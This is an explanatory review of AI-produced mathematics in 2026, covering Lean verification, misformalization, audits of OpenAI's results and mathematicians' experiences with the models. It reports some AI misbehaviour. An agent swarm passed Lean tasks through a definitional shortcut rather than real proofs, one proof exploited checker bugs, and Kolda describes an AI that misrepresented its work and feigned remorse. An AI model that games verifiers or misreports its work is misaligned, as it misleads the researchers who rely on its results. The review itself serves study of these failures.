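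*Lean 4.32.2* (Lean Language Reference, 2026) reports that Comparator did not protect against this kernel bug. Nanoda, a separate checker, did not share the bug, but Kumar showed that one proof could exploit both it and a different bug in nanoda. An ordinary mistake is very unlikely to trigger the kernel bug, because exploiting it takes a program written to make the kernel accept an invalid proof. A second checker is most useful when training has rewarded a model simply for getting its proofs accepted.

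### When a formal statement means something else

If a file defines "prime" as "greater than 1", Lean will accept a valid proof that n² + n + 41 is "prime" for every n, and the list of axioms will look normal. The definition is a *misformalization*, a formal statement or definition that differs in meaning from the intended mathematics. The kernel cannot detect it because nothing in the code records what the author meant.

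Models sometimes exploit this. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (Gusev and Bernal Neira, 2026) cites a case study by Davide Paglieri and colleagues in which a swarm of research agents passed 34 of 71 Lean tasks by using a shortcut in a definition instead of a real proof. Like the figure of 19 in 44, this count comes from a single setting.

Translation into Lean can also remove a statement's content. *CompCert4Lean* (2026) describes how coding agents translated a verified C compiler into Lean. The first full audit found that 1,091 propositions had become "True", which is trivial to prove. The project's main file also imported none of the translated modules, so a successful build had not checked any of them. The team fixed both problems before relying on later checks.

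Less obvious mismatches come from Lean's conventions. *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) gives the example of a text that defines n as the smallest natural number for which x + y = n has no solution in natural numbers. No such n exists, because x = n and y = 0 is always a solution. But Lean's function for the smallest member of a set returns 0 when the set is empty, so n becomes 0 and Lean accepts later calculations with it, although the original text makes no sense.

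Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no program can always tell whether a definition like this refers to anything. They conclude that faithful translation is, in general, harder than any computational problem. This rules out a translator that is perfect on every possible text, but it doesn't show how often translators fail on ordinary papers, which usually prove that an object exists before using it.

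Swapping the order of "for every" and "there exists" can also weaken a statement. Venturim and colleagues examined a Lean version of a theorem about sets without three equally spaced members. In the original theorem, one constant must work for all such sets, but the Lean version lets the constant depend on the set. Some attempts at Paul Nelson's First Proof question weakened the problem in the same way.

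### How often the statements are wrong

For *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026), Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues wrote Lean statements, without proofs, for the main results of 50 papers from the journal over ten months. They then reviewed every statement by hand and had Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol look for remaining errors.

The models found no significant problem in 32 cases. In 11 cases (22%), the human formalizers had made a mistake that their own review had missed. In the other seven, the published theorem lacked an assumption and was false as printed. Most of these omissions were trivial. For example, one theorem bounds a positive probability by an expression with a factor of log ℓ, which is zero when ℓ = 1, so the theorem needs ℓ ≥ 2.

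Browning and colleagues fixed every problem before releasing the statements and know of no misformalization found since. By 2 October, outside teams had submitted accepted proofs of 40 of the 50 statements. A proof shows that a formal statement is true, but not that it is as strong as the original theorem.

FormalConjectures, a larger collection that consists mainly of open problems, contained 3,604 formal statements on the same date and had merged 511 fixes for misformalizations. This is about one fix for every seven statements, but the error rate may differ because one fix may cover several statements, one statement may need several fixes, and some errors may remain undiscovered. Errors in open problems are harder to notice because there is no known proof to compare with the statement.

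The Annals audit shows that models can find misformalizations that specialists overlook, but the models' verdicts still need checking. Venturim and colleagues built a tool that combines a model's judgement of each statement with an automatic search for placeholders. On 98 definitions and results from three papers, it assigned the correct status about 92% of the time with either GPT-6 Sol or Gemini 3.8 Flash. When the Gemini version reported an item as fully formalized, it was wrong 18% of the time. The GPT version never made this error, but it recognised only about half of the fully formalized items. Only seven of the 98 items were fully formalized, so these last figures are rough.

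A larger project relied on such judgements and failed. In spring 2026, Meta announced that it had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into about 500,000 lines of Lean, with other models doing most of the checking that the Lean matched the textbooks. In comments that Bastounis and colleagues quote, Jack McCarthy examined one book for which Meta claimed to have formalized 56% of the target statements, and could not find a formalized statement without a fatal error. Brian Nugent found that the parts proved in the algebraic geometry folder were exactly those already in Mathlib.

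### A correct Lean proof of a flawed argument

Even a faithful statement with a valid Lean proof does not show that the accompanying paper is correct. Bastounis and colleagues demonstrate this with the polynomial p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1, which is never negative when x is at least −1. They gave GPT-6 Astra a "proof" based on the factorization

p(x) = (x − 1)(x + 1)²,

and asked it to write the argument in Lean. The factorization is wrong. At x = 0 it gives −1, while p(0) = 1. The model returned a valid Lean proof based on the correct factorization, (x − 1)²(x + 1).

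Someone who saw only that the Lean code compiled might conclude that the written proof was right. In a second example, the written proof was correct but the model replaced its argument with a shorter one. Both results follow from how *autoformalization*, a model's translation of ordinary mathematics into formal code, usually works. The model revises its code until Lean accepts it, and nothing in this loop compares the code with the original argument. If a written step is false, the model has to find a different argument.

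The same thing happened in OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem. The company's agents found the proof in 88 hours, and formalizing and checking it in Lean took another 17, according to Gusev and Bernal Neira. Bastounis and colleagues compared two estimates in the paper with the closest results in the Lean code.

The first estimate bounds a function's derivatives after an operation that undoes differentiation in one direction. To bound the first m derivatives of the result, the paper uses m + 4 derivatives of the original function, while the Lean version uses m + 5. The paper's shorter argument depends on an infinite sum that converges, so its stronger estimate is probably right, but the Lean proof doesn't establish it. In the second estimate, which concerns fluid pressure, the Lean version's bound contains a quantity that the paper's doesn't, and its proof uses a different method.

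Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that the paper is wrong, and they accept that the Lean code proves the theorem. The mismatches matter to a mathematician who wants to reuse the four-derivative estimate, because only the written argument supports that step, but not to someone who only wants to know whether the theorem is true. When the researchers told GPT-6 Astra which estimate they suspected, it found each discrepancy in just over three minutes, although confirming them by hand was slow.

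### Reviews of OpenAI's ten results

The ten results that OpenAI announced on 1 August also came with Lean proofs. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs*, assessed 18 reports on these results, collected by 27 August. They judged how much checking each report covered but did not recheck every proof themselves. They found no confirmed substantive error in any of the main results, and the records for the main Lean proofs listed no placeholders. The code specified Lean 4.32.0, which predates the July kernel fix, so it is worth rerunning on a later version.

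The most serious reservation concerned a proof about the volume of certain convex shapes. One reviewer asked for minor revisions, while another asked for major ones because some passages were too compressed to verify. Neither reviewer found an error. As with Navier–Stokes, this leaves doubt about the written argument but not about the formal theorem.

An early audit mistakenly reported an error in a proof about repeated quantum games. A formula seemed to use the probability of success instead of failure because software had dropped the bar over the symbol, which indicated failure, when extracting text from the PDF. The auditors withdrew the objection. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen presumed that the proof was correct because it had reportedly been formalized. Yuen had proved a weaker version in 2016 and still expected to need time to digest the new argument.

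In a dispute over another of the ten results, both sides used Lean code. Alain Connes conjectured that groups of a certain kind can be recovered from an algebra built from them. OpenAI's result describes infinitely many different groups of this kind that all have the same algebra, which would make the conjecture false. In September, theHigherGeometer (2026) quoted the abstract of a paper that called this disproof invalid and concluded, "The conjecture remains open." According to the abstract, the paper traces OpenAI's construction through 37,000 lines of Lean, identifies two independent failures, and formalizes both without placeholders.

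Unless the kernel is faulty, Lean cannot prove both a statement and its opposite, so at least one side's formal statements must mean something different from what its prose claims. The conjecture is false in any case, because *ICC property (T) groups without W\*-superrigidity* (2026) had given a separate counterexample in August, a pair of different groups with the same algebra. It also says OpenAI's construction produces an infinite family of such groups. The one report on this result in Sienicki and Sienicki's audit found the construction sound, though they point out that a single pair does not confirm the infinite family.

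A Lean proof may also cover only part of what a company announces. In December, OpenAI posted six papers about four-dimensional spaces that have the topology of a sphere but a different smooth structure. GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026) reports that Lean accepted a proof that one such space exists, which is enough to disprove the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. The papers also claim that infinitely many such spaces exist, which the accepted theorem does not cover.

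### Fermat's Last Theorem and the finite simple groups

In September 2026 Anthropic announced a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (2026) describes how dozens of agents wrote the proof in 11 days under one researcher. The proof is 13 million lines long, but a reader can check the one-line statement in a minute and leave the rest to Lean's kernel. The proof's length therefore adds almost no work for a person deciding whether to trust the theorem.

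The classification of finite simple groups, the basic building blocks of all finite groups, is harder to state because it has to define every group on its list. The human proof runs to about 15,000 pages across many papers. In October, Axiom Math announced in *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) that dozens of agents, directed by its staff, had formalized it in 24 days. The work exposed errors, mostly minor, in the published arguments. Having to satisfy Lean at every step helped here, because it forced the agents to deal with gaps that human readers had passed over. The result also supports later work, including several theorems in the Annals collection that have short statements but depend on the classification.

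### What formalization costs and where it works

Agents have greatly reduced the time needed to formalize a proof, taking 17 hours for Navier–Stokes and 24 days for the classification. Writing and reviewing trustworthy statements is still slow. The 50 Annals statements took people ten months. Formalization also takes more work when Mathlib lacks some of the necessary mathematics, because the team has to build what is missing. This helps explain why fewer than half of OpenAI's October results came with a complete Lean proof.

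Browning and colleagues chose their 50 papers from 207 that the journal had published since 2020. They began with the theorems that were easiest to state in Lean, while trying to cover a range of subjects.

| Subject | Papers considered | Main theorems stated in Lean |
|---|---|---|
| Combinatorics | 13 | 8 |
| Convex and discrete geometry | 10 | 6 |
| Number theory | 50 | 20 |
| Group theory | 20 | 8 |
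| Algebraic geometry | 54 | 8 |
| Differential geometry | 27 | 3 |
| Partial differential equations | 29 | 2 |
| Topological and Lie groups | 16 | 0 |

The team rated 40 of the 207 theorems as ready to state with Mathlib's existing definitions, and 30 as needing definitions that would be a major research project in themselves. Many theorems in symplectic geometry, for example, were essentially impossible to state. In other areas the definitions exist, but it can be unclear which one a paper uses. A "solution" of a differential equation can mean a smooth function or something much weaker, and for some papers the team had to ask the authors which meaning they intended.

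Outside pure mathematics, the definitions also have to match the real world. *Verifying deployed bytecode against executable EVM semantics* proves properties of programs that run on the Ethereum blockchain, but the proofs apply only if the formal definitions describe how Ethereum behaves. Tests can support this assumption, but no theorem can establish it. Similarly, a Lean proof in physics can show that a conclusion follows from a model of a system, but not that the model is right.

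## What mathematicians report from using the models

In April 2026, 4% of new mathematics preprints acknowledged using AI. By August, 25% did, according to *In August, 25% of math preprints acknowledged AI use* (Abrishami, 2026). Real use may be higher. *Early career researcher responses to AI in math* (Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, 2026) surveyed 268 graduate students and postdocs from 17 September to 8 October, and one student doubted that authors disclose the full extent of their AI use.

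Mathematicians who use the models know things that referees' grades leave out, such as how long an error took to find, how the model responded to an objection, and whether the help was worth the trouble. Their accounts are not a random sample, though, and those from early 2026 or before describe older models.

### Mistakes inside fluent prose

In February 2026, Martin Hairer told the New York Times what he had seen in First Proof's preliminary tests of GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Deep Think. In the interview, reprinted in The Star as *These mathematicians are putting AI to the test*, he said the models wrote at length about easy steps and said very little about the crucial ones. Some answers reminded him of a weak undergraduate who knows the start and the end of an argument and joins them with "and therefore". He found checking the answers "intellectually painful" because they all sounded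 equally certain.

In Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*, Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto, who had no part in running First Proof, said the models had solved perhaps eight of the ten problems in the first round but had also produced "thousands and thousands of pages of garbage". In the same article, Mohammed Abouzaid said that nobody who knew what the words meant would make some of these mistakes. Such mistakes may be hard to find partly because experienced referees look first where human authors tend to slip. The results still exceeded Litt's expectations, and he thought AI tools would help him do the best work of his life within five years.

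Accounts of later models contain the same complaint. In May 2026, when the leading models included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, Pavel Etingof of MIT wrote a guide for students, *Use of AI in mathematical research*. He warns that a model can solve a hard problem correctly and also produce an argument that depends on something as absurd as all odd numbers being prime. Anyone would reject that assumption if it were written out, but the model often leaves it unstated.

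In *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)*, published on 3 October 2026, Najib Idrissi of Université Paris Cité worries about passages where an extra hypothesis slips in, or where a construction is called natural without a check that its parts are compatible (Idrissi, 2026). In his experience, a model can write a lot of sensible mathematics around one such mistake, and polishing the text makes the gap harder to notice. First Proof's referees found much the same faults in June. Idrissi still uses models often, though he doesn't say which ones, and sees no reason to let a model prove a lemma but not the main theorem.

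### What happens after an objection

Lauren Williams told the New York Times in February that one model working on her problem gave a final answer, found a problem with it, gave a revised answer, and kept repeating this cycle without stopping. Tamara Kolda reported that month in *The Future of Math Research in the Age of AI* that, on bad days, she had seen an AI system misrepresent what it had done, "feign remorse when called out" and then do the same thing again. One respondent quoted by Brandenberger and colleagues said that a model kept defending inaccurate definitions when questioned further, until the respondent told it outright that they were wrong.

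In *Large Language Models in Math* (August 2026), Aaron Pixton of the University of Michigan describes asking a model to prove a statement using an approach he suggested. The proof had four nontrivial steps. The first contained a small observation that was new to him, but the other three relied on believable lemmas with sketchy or incorrect justifications. He spent a few days trying to understand the lemmas and get the model to fix its arguments, then gave up and found a better argument himself.

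Another survey respondent gets more candid replies. When asked to carry out one of the respondent's ideas, the model usually reports that it failed and gives either a counterexample or a "target" lemma that is almost harder than the original statement. This model and Pixton's may have reduced their problems to similarly difficult lemmas, but this respondent knew immediately that the lemma was unproved, while Pixton needed days to find out.

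Etingof recommends running an author-and-critic loop by hand to avoid some of this reading. The user gives the proof to another model, or back to the same one, with the note "I am skeptical", and reads it only if author and critic both end up accepting it. Idrissi similarly asks two or three other models to find what is wrong with a promising argument. Both mathematicians warn against treating agreement between models as confirmation, because models share errors. The method is useful mainly for rejecting proofs, since a person can often check a specific objection quickly.

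### When reading costs more than writing

Etingof says that writing a text oneself is usually more efficient and reliable than debugging one a model wrote. Pixton sometimes doesn't try to verify a long proof, especially if it answers a side question he cares little about. People who never used the model can also lose time to its output. One survey respondent needed to understand an entirely AI-generated paper, could not make sense of its main theorem, and found that none of its human authors could explain it clearly. The respondent's project had been stalled for several weeks.

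*Judging What We Cannot Solve* (2026) quotes two earlier accounts, both from 2025. Jang and Ryu reported that about 80% of the arguments they got from ChatGPT were incorrect, and Dobriban sometimes needed days to supply details that GPT-5 had skipped.

A simple calculation shows when reading is worthwhile. Suppose a mathematician could prove a lemma alone in W hours, or could read a model's proof carefully in R hours, and the proof is correct with probability p. If it is wrong, the mathematician still has to prove the lemma, so using the model takes on average

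R + (1 − p)W

hours. This is less than W only if R is less than pW. For a lemma that takes ten hours to prove by hand, reading pays off at p = 20% only if it takes less than two hours. At p = 70%, it can take up to seven. The calculation assumes that the reader always spots a wrong proof, which flatters the model. It also assumes that a wrong proof is worthless, which is unfair to it, since Pixton got one useful observation from his.

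*The Shape of Math To Come*, an essay from October 2025, describes a hypothetical system that writes 100 papers a day, 99 of them completely correct. A user would still have to read all 100 to find the flawed one, and checking a research paper may not be much easier than writing it. The essay therefore argues for a system that writes ten papers a year with formally verified proofs. This is a reasonable preference for someone who builds on the results, because an argument that relied on ten of the unverified papers would have only about a 90% chance that all ten were correct. Formal verification matters less to someone looking for ideas, and the essay notes that human papers contain errors too.

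### Where the models save time

Most of the favourable accounts are about answers that are quick to check. A reporter for the newsletter Understanding AI interviewed more than 20 mathematicians at the International Congress of Mathematicians in July 2026. *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them* reports that the most common use was learning about techniques from unfamiliar parts of the literature. Vasiliy Neckrasov, a graduate student at Brandeis, said he used to face "a giant textbook for 500 pages" without knowing whether it would help, but a model can now point him to the results he needs.

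In August 2025, Pixton suspected that every finite connected graph has a natural vector space of polynomials whose dimension equals the graph's number of spanning trees (ways of connecting all its points without a loop). Such a result is hard to find with keywords, but a model's search quickly got him close to what he was looking for. Another article in Scientific American reports that Gemini found an offhand remark in a 1981 paper that solved one of Erdős's problems.

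Search results can still be wrong. When Gilbert and other mathematicians prepared problems for First Proof's second round, models without web access made up references. Etingof says that a model may guess the contents of a paywalled paper from its abstract. However, a user who opens the source will usually discover the error before relying on the result.

Reports about routine lemmas conflict, even within the survey. One respondent said that a lemma which once took a few days to prove now takes an hour. Another spent two weeks on a technical proof that turned out to be wrong, after which AI immediately found a much shorter one. A third tested a model on a small lemma. The model correctly identified the lemma as true, but also described it as well known, failed to produce the citations it had mentioned, and gave a faulty proof. The respondent called the experience "a complete and utter waste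 of time and money". The quoted comments do not name the models or the lemmas, so it is impossible to tell why the results differed so much.

Mathematicians report better results with counterexamples. Andrew Sutherland, who wrote parts of Etingof's guide, says AI is often better at disproving conjectures than proving them. Alonso Castillo-Ramirez of the University of Guadalajara told Understanding AI that ChatGPT had constructed a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that change according to a fixed rule, with special properties he needed. He thought it would have been very difficult to find even with a computer program. Models also propose false counterexamples, as Schmitt noted in 2025, but testing an example usually takes less time than reading a proof.

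Pixton likewise finds models most helpful for sanity checks. He writes down a statement he is unsure of and asks whether it has an easy counterexample or a standard proof. The reply can take up to three hours, so he often asks before a break. If the model instead gives a long argument that the statement is true, he has to check it, which may not be worth the effort. He estimates that models speed up his research by no more than about 15%, because coding and literature searches never took up much of his time. One survey respondent reports a significant increase in the speed and strength of results, but gives no figure.

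Relying on AI for ideas can also lead mathematicians to miss things that no error check would reveal. One respondent who gets a steady supply of ideas from AI had missed some obvious observations because the AI had not suggested them.

### Finding errors in human papers

Castillo-Ramirez (2026), in *Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?*, describes using AI to check a few dozen published papers in areas that interest him. The AI flagged a mistake in five, and he checked each one himself and confirmed that it was real.

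One mathematician gave ChatGPT 5.6 Sol a 2023 paper of his own because it ended with a subtle calculation that he had long been unsure about. The model reported that the proof of one theorem described certain transformations incorrectly but that the theorem still seemed to hold. His co-author, Ramón Ruiz-Medina, had noticed the same problem a few months earlier. Some of the other errors flagged were more serious because they came with counterexamples to published theorems.

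Mistakes of this kind are probably common. In the audit of *Annals of Mathematics* papers, seven of 50 theorems were false as printed, although mostly for trivial reasons. If a model flags a lemma as failing for n = 2 and gives the reason, Castillo-Ramirez can confirm it in minutes, whereas certifying every proof in a paper could take weeks. With a long AI proof, by contrast, the reader has to find the weak point.

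Five correct flags are a small sample. Even if only 55% of such flags were correct in the long run, all five would be correct about one time in 20. More importantly, Castillo-Ramirez doesn't know how many mistakes the AI missed, and he says that a paper isn't necessarily correct just because the AI finds nothing wrong with it. Michael Rozynski commented under the post that models learn from a literature that contains errors and may therefore overlook more errors than users expect.

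In a less favourable account from May, Etingof found models good at catching misprints and mismatched notation but worse at finding subtle mathematical errors. He recommends giving the model about ten pages at a time and telling it to be critical. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a November paper about a family of open models, says that models also tend to confuse important errors with harmless typos. The two can look alike, since writing "n ≥ 1" instead of "n ≥ 2" may be harmless or may make a theorem false. One survey respondent saw a related weakness in programming, where a model found a syntax error but missed that the code calculated the wrong thing.

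### Correct proofs that nobody understands

Some mathematicians have a complaint that would remain even if the models stopped making errors. Stepan Nesterov, a doctoral student at Stanford, published his version, *Can AI truly prove anything?*, on 29 September 2026. He starts from David Hilbert's definition of a proof as a list of formal statements, each of which is either an axiom or follows from two earlier ones, as B follows from A and "A implies B". Nesterov says mathematicians accepted this definition and boasted of dealing in objective truth. He calls that "a convenient lie", because he knows of nobody who has tried to publish a paper whose proofs strictly follow Hilbert's system.

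Nesterov compares proofs with computer programs. A neural network can beat a grandmaster at chess although nobody can explain its moves in terms of chess, and people accept this because they regard a program as something that runs, whether or not anyone understands it. He does not think mathematics should adopt this attitude. According to Alonso's *Reseña de «Can AI truly prove anything?»* (2026), Nesterov would call a result that people can verify but not understand "simply correct", and reserve "mathematically proved" for results that people understand.

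Benjamin Friedman, a postdoc at the Université du Québec à Montréal, makes a similar argument in Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026). Friedman believes claims that Lean has verified, but regards doing so as basically an appeal to authority. By his standard, he doesn't know that OpenAI's October results are true until he has studied them and convinced himself.

This standard is strict, since mathematicians have always used theorems whose proofs they have not read. Idrissi thinks knowing that a statement is true can be enormously valuable even if the proof explains nothing, but that the work isn't finished until somebody understands why it is true. One survey respondent cared less about the method: "I just wanted to know, and however I get to know is fine."

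Neither Nesterov's distinction nor Friedman's standard makes a verified theorem less likely to be true. But understanding helps people notice misformalizations, which Lean cannot detect.

### Why the accounts differ

The type of problem explains some of the disagreement. Many of Pixton's questions are open-ended, such as finding a good formula for some quantity, and he says models have more trouble with these than with requests to prove or disprove a statement. Someone who mostly needs technical lemmas could reasonably judge the same model differently.

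Dates also explain some of the difference between these reports, but less than one might expect. Pixton wrote in August that the base rate of success on hard problems was "quite low". Two months later, after OpenAI's October release, Tim Santens told Proofs and Prompts that one of its theorems was a result he had thought was "complete science fiction". Both can be right, because Santens was reacting to successes that OpenAI had selected, while Pixton was describing what happens when a user asks about a hard problem. Few now dispute that models can solve some hard problems. *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026), published in September, contains a declaration in which 25 Fields medallists credit models with solving major open problems in many fields.

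Prompts and checking habits probably matter too. Before reading a proof, Etingof and Idrissi have models look for flaws in it, whereas Pixton spent days working on three bad lemmas himself. But nobody has compared these habits on the same problems, and many accounts omit the model or prompt used.

Surveys have not filled this gap. Brandenberger and colleagues asked about careers, motivation and uses of AI, but not about how often users met errors. One respondent complained that the survey never asked about AI's competence, and called AI "deeply incompetent at original research". The published comments are a random selection of about half the free responses, and almost all the answers predate OpenAI's October release. Later that month, Hagen started a public questionnaire (*Informal questionnaire for researchers*, 2026), which also asks about respondents' positions and circumstances. Hagen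 says that it is not a rigorous survey.

*IMProofBench* comes closest to measuring the models' errors. The mathematicians who wrote its problems also classified the faults in the models' answers. Logical errors were the most common kind and appeared in 40% of Claude Opus 4.6's responses. The mathematicians also judged that about 60% of GPT-5.4's attempts offered insights that could help an expert. These figures come from early-2026 models answering set problems, so they don't show how often errors occur in everyday use.

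Mathematicians' accounts don't divide neatly into favourable ones from people with financial ties to AI companies and critical ones from people without them. The New York Times reported in February that none of First Proof's authors had ties to AI companies, and Gilbert wrote in June that nobody was funding her. Both Hairer and Gilbert reported faults, but Gilbert also described a colleague's surprise when models turned recent papers into a new research-level question. Jacob Tsimerman, who expects AI to become "robustly superhuman" at mathematicians' current work, announced in July that he was joining OpenAI's safety team, partly because that prospect worries him. Free access to models is a smaller tie that is easier to overlook. Of the 181 survey respondents who said how they paid for their AI subscriptions, 12% had free access from an AI lab.

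## How errors limit use in research

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems. The next day it withdrew three because of a single wrong sign, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). It also revised 14 others.

The manuscripts were cheap to produce. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* estimates that the average result took as much computation as about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking. Leech and colleagues convert this, very roughly, to between $100 and $1,000 per result.

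Reading the manuscripts takes a lot of specialist time. After the withdrawals, 300 of the remaining 719 manuscripts (42%) had a Lean proof of their main result, according to the Chinese technology publication 机器之心's *刚刚，OpenAI撤回了三篇AI数学论文，竟是因为符号写错了* (2026). About 60% of the problems had at least one manuscript with such a proof. First Proof's June referees needed about a day and a half of specialist time for each solution of at most 12 pages. At that rate, the 419 manuscripts without a Lean proof would take about 630 specialist days, or two and a half working years, and some are far longer than 12 pages.

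### One wrong sign and three papers

The three withdrawn papers were about the Hodge conjecture, one of the Millennium Prize Problems. It concerns spaces defined by polynomial equations, and predicts which of their topological features come from smaller spaces inside them that polynomial equations also define. Mathematicians call such features *algebraic*. OpenAI's withdrawal notices, as 机器之心 explains them, allow a reader to follow the damage from one step to the next:

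1. The first paper set out to prove that certain features of some eight-dimensional spaces are algebraic. In a key argument it gave the sign of one type of geometric operation as +1. By the paper's own conventions, the sign is −1.
2. The sign enters a count whose terms have to cancel. With the correct sign they don't cancel, so the count is not zero.
3. The paper then applied a classical theorem that requires this count to be zero. The theorem therefore doesn't apply.
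4. The rest of the paper's construction rested on that theorem.
5. Two further papers, on a much-studied family of spaces called K3 surfaces, borrowed the construction, so their proofs failed too.

A single sign error can change whether a theorem applies. As a simplified example, suppose the count is 1 − s, where s is the sign. The theorem applies if s = +1, which makes the count 0, but not if s = −1, which makes it 2.

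The argument applies a real theorem where its condition fails, as several of the First Proof solutions do, but here the cause was a one-character slip. A reader of either K3 paper would have had to go back to the first paper and recompute the sign.

OpenAI stressed in all three notices that it was withdrawing the proofs, and that the statements might still be true. It archived the old versions and renamed the group of results that included the papers, whose old name referred to theorems about all projective K3 surfaces. The group's central claim, a proof of the Hodge conjecture for a class of spaces called CM abelian varieties, still stands. Only the references changed in the new version of that paper.

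The faulty paper was dated 18 September, 18 days before the release, and the error became known about a day after publication. OpenAI did not say who found it, so it is unclear whether outside readers did.

### Why 17 corrections do not give an error rate

Of the 722 manuscripts, three (0.4%) were withdrawn and 14 were revised, for a combined 2.4%. These figures don't reliably show how many manuscripts contain errors, because they include only errors that someone had found by the time of the count.

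Suppose specialists had carefully read 5% of the 419 manuscripts without a Lean proof, or about 21, and had found one fatal error. That would suggest an error rate of about 5%, or about 20 manuscripts with fatal errors. If they had read half of the manuscripts and found only one, the rate would be about 0.5%. Nobody has published how many manuscripts specialists had read, so the withdrawals are consistent with either rate. Readers also don't choose papers at random. The Hodge results had attracted more attention than most, so readers were more likely to find an error there early.

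The three withdrawals also stem from one error, since two of the papers failed only because of the first. The 14 revisions were of very different kinds. Six were in complex geometry, four in statistical physics, two in symplectic geometry and one on fluids that can carry out computations. The last only removed an outdated reference from a number theory paper. Another 13 manuscripts, not counted among the 14, had only their references updated.

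One revision concerned a conjecture of Simon Donaldson in symplectic geometry. The main result has a Lean proof and did not change. But the paper also claimed a stronger side result, which OpenAI narrowed to a special case, adding a counterexample to the general claim. A mathematician who used the original side result because the paper had a Lean proof would have relied on a false statement. As one would expect, 机器之心 found that nearly all of the withdrawn and substantially revised material lay outside the parts checked in Lean, though a single sign error accounts for all of the withdrawals.

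Dependencies between papers will matter more as people build on the release. OpenAI's 62-page proof on Hilbert's tenth problem for fractions concludes that no algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation, whether it has a solution in fractions. Leech and colleagues point out that the proof depends on two other new results from the same release, both unconfirmed when they wrote on 10 October. If each of the three proofs independently had a 95% chance of being right, the chance that the whole argument is sound would be 86%. Checking the two supporting results in Lean would raise this to about 95%.

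By contrast, four other papers in the release cite the 199-page proof that the Riemann zeta function has no zeros in a certain strip. That proof came with a Lean version whose statement takes nine lines and uses the standard library's definition of the function, so the proof's length is much less of a problem for the papers that cite it.

### A reported error that was not there

Checking also produces false alarms. Sienicki and Sienicki themselves made the mistaken objection to OpenAI's proof about repeated quantum games in an August 2026 audit, after software dropped a bar from a formula. They explain in their later review that the objection was plausible for the altered formula and could even support a counterexample to it. The mathematics behind the objection could therefore have been correct and still not applied to OpenAI's proof.

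A model asked to check a paper may receive only the extracted text and never see the page. Sienicki and Sienicki recommend checking the original source whenever an objection depends on a sign, an index or a hypothesis. They also recommend keeping a record of withdrawn objections and why they were withdrawn, so that nobody repeats them.

### When a model's output saves time

The simple calculation in the previous section assumed that a reader always spots a wrong proof. Without that assumption, two more quantities matter. Let W be the hours a mathematician would need without the model, R the hours needed to check its output, and p the chance that the output is right. Let d be the chance that the check catches a wrong output, and L the hours that people lose if it doesn't. Using the model then costs on average

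R + (1 − p) × (d × W + (1 − d) × L)

hours. The mathematician always spends R. If the output is wrong and the check catches it, the mathematician does the work by hand, which takes W. If the check misses it, somebody eventually loses L. The model saves time overall if the total is less than W.

The numbers in this table are invented, but the differences between the rows are realistic.

| Use | Hours by hand (W) | Hours to check (R) | Chance right (p) | Chance a check catches an error (d) | Hours lost to a missed error (L) | Average hours with the model |
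|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterexample that a program can test | 10 | 0.5 | 20% | 100% | – | 8.5 |
| Lemma inside a paper | 20 | 5 | 70% | 90% | 200 | 16.4 |
| Long proof that others build on | 1,000 | 200 | 70% | 80% | 10,000 | 1,040 |
| The same proof, checked in Lean | 1,000 | 50 | 70% | 99% | 10,000 | 377 |

Asking a model for a counterexample is worthwhile even if it is wrong four times out of five, as long as a wrong answer wastes only half an hour. Similarly, a mathematician who wants a strategy to try doesn't need the model's proof to be correct, and will soon find out if the strategy fails.

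Using the model saves 3.6 hours per lemma on average, but the saving would disappear if a missed error wasted 320 hours instead of 200. False alarms would also reduce it. If the check rejected one in ten correct proofs, the mathematician would redo those by hand, and the average time per lemma would rise to 17.8 hours.

The model is as reliable on the long proof as on the lemma, and it could save far more work. Using it is still slightly worse than not using it, because a proof that passes the check has about an 8% chance of being wrong, and an error would waste 1,000 hours of work at each of the ten research groups that depend on the result.

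Two changes would reverse that conclusion. A write-up clear enough to halve the reading time would lower the average to 940 hours. A Lean proof would lower it much further, because people need to read only the statement and its definitions. The 1% in the last row allows for the possibility that readers misunderstand the formal statement, and the row leaves out the cost of computation.

The comparison is also biased against the model, since it assumes that work done by hand has no errors. If a human proof of this length had a 2% chance of containing an unnoticed error, the expected loss would raise its total from 1,000 hours to 1,200. Using the model with an ordinary check would then be the better choice, at a total of 1,088 hours. Nobody has measured these error rates for human and AI proofs of comparable length, so it is not known which option is better for major results.

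### Who pays for a missed error

The person who publishes a proof rarely bears all of the loss L. Suppose the long proof's author bears a tenth of it, 1,000 hours, and other people bear the rest. By checking the proof, the author loses 500 hours on average, including the work of replacing it if the check finds an error. By publishing it unchecked, the author loses an average of only 300 hours, but the total loss for everyone, including the author, averages 3,000. On these numbers, checking loses the author less time than not checking only if the author's share of L is above about 18%.

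Rules about responsibility are meant to close that gap. The Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics, which a working group published on 2 June 2026, calls for transparency, disclosure, human responsibility and independently verifiable results, according to Sienicki and Sienicki. Their own review project asked reviewers to disclose what they had checked, any conflicts of interest and any substantial help from AI. It then sorted reports into three groups: those written by people without such help, those written by people with it, and those that an AI system wrote or led and a named person checked and adopted. The project left a report unclassified if the record did not show which group it belonged to, because a missing disclosure doesn't prove that nobody used AI.

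Readers who see a disclosure know to be careful, but not where the error is. Under these rules, anyone who adopts an AI-written review must have checked the mathematics well enough to answer for the verdict. This requirement is more demanding than disclosure, and it is the one that affects the author's incentive described above.

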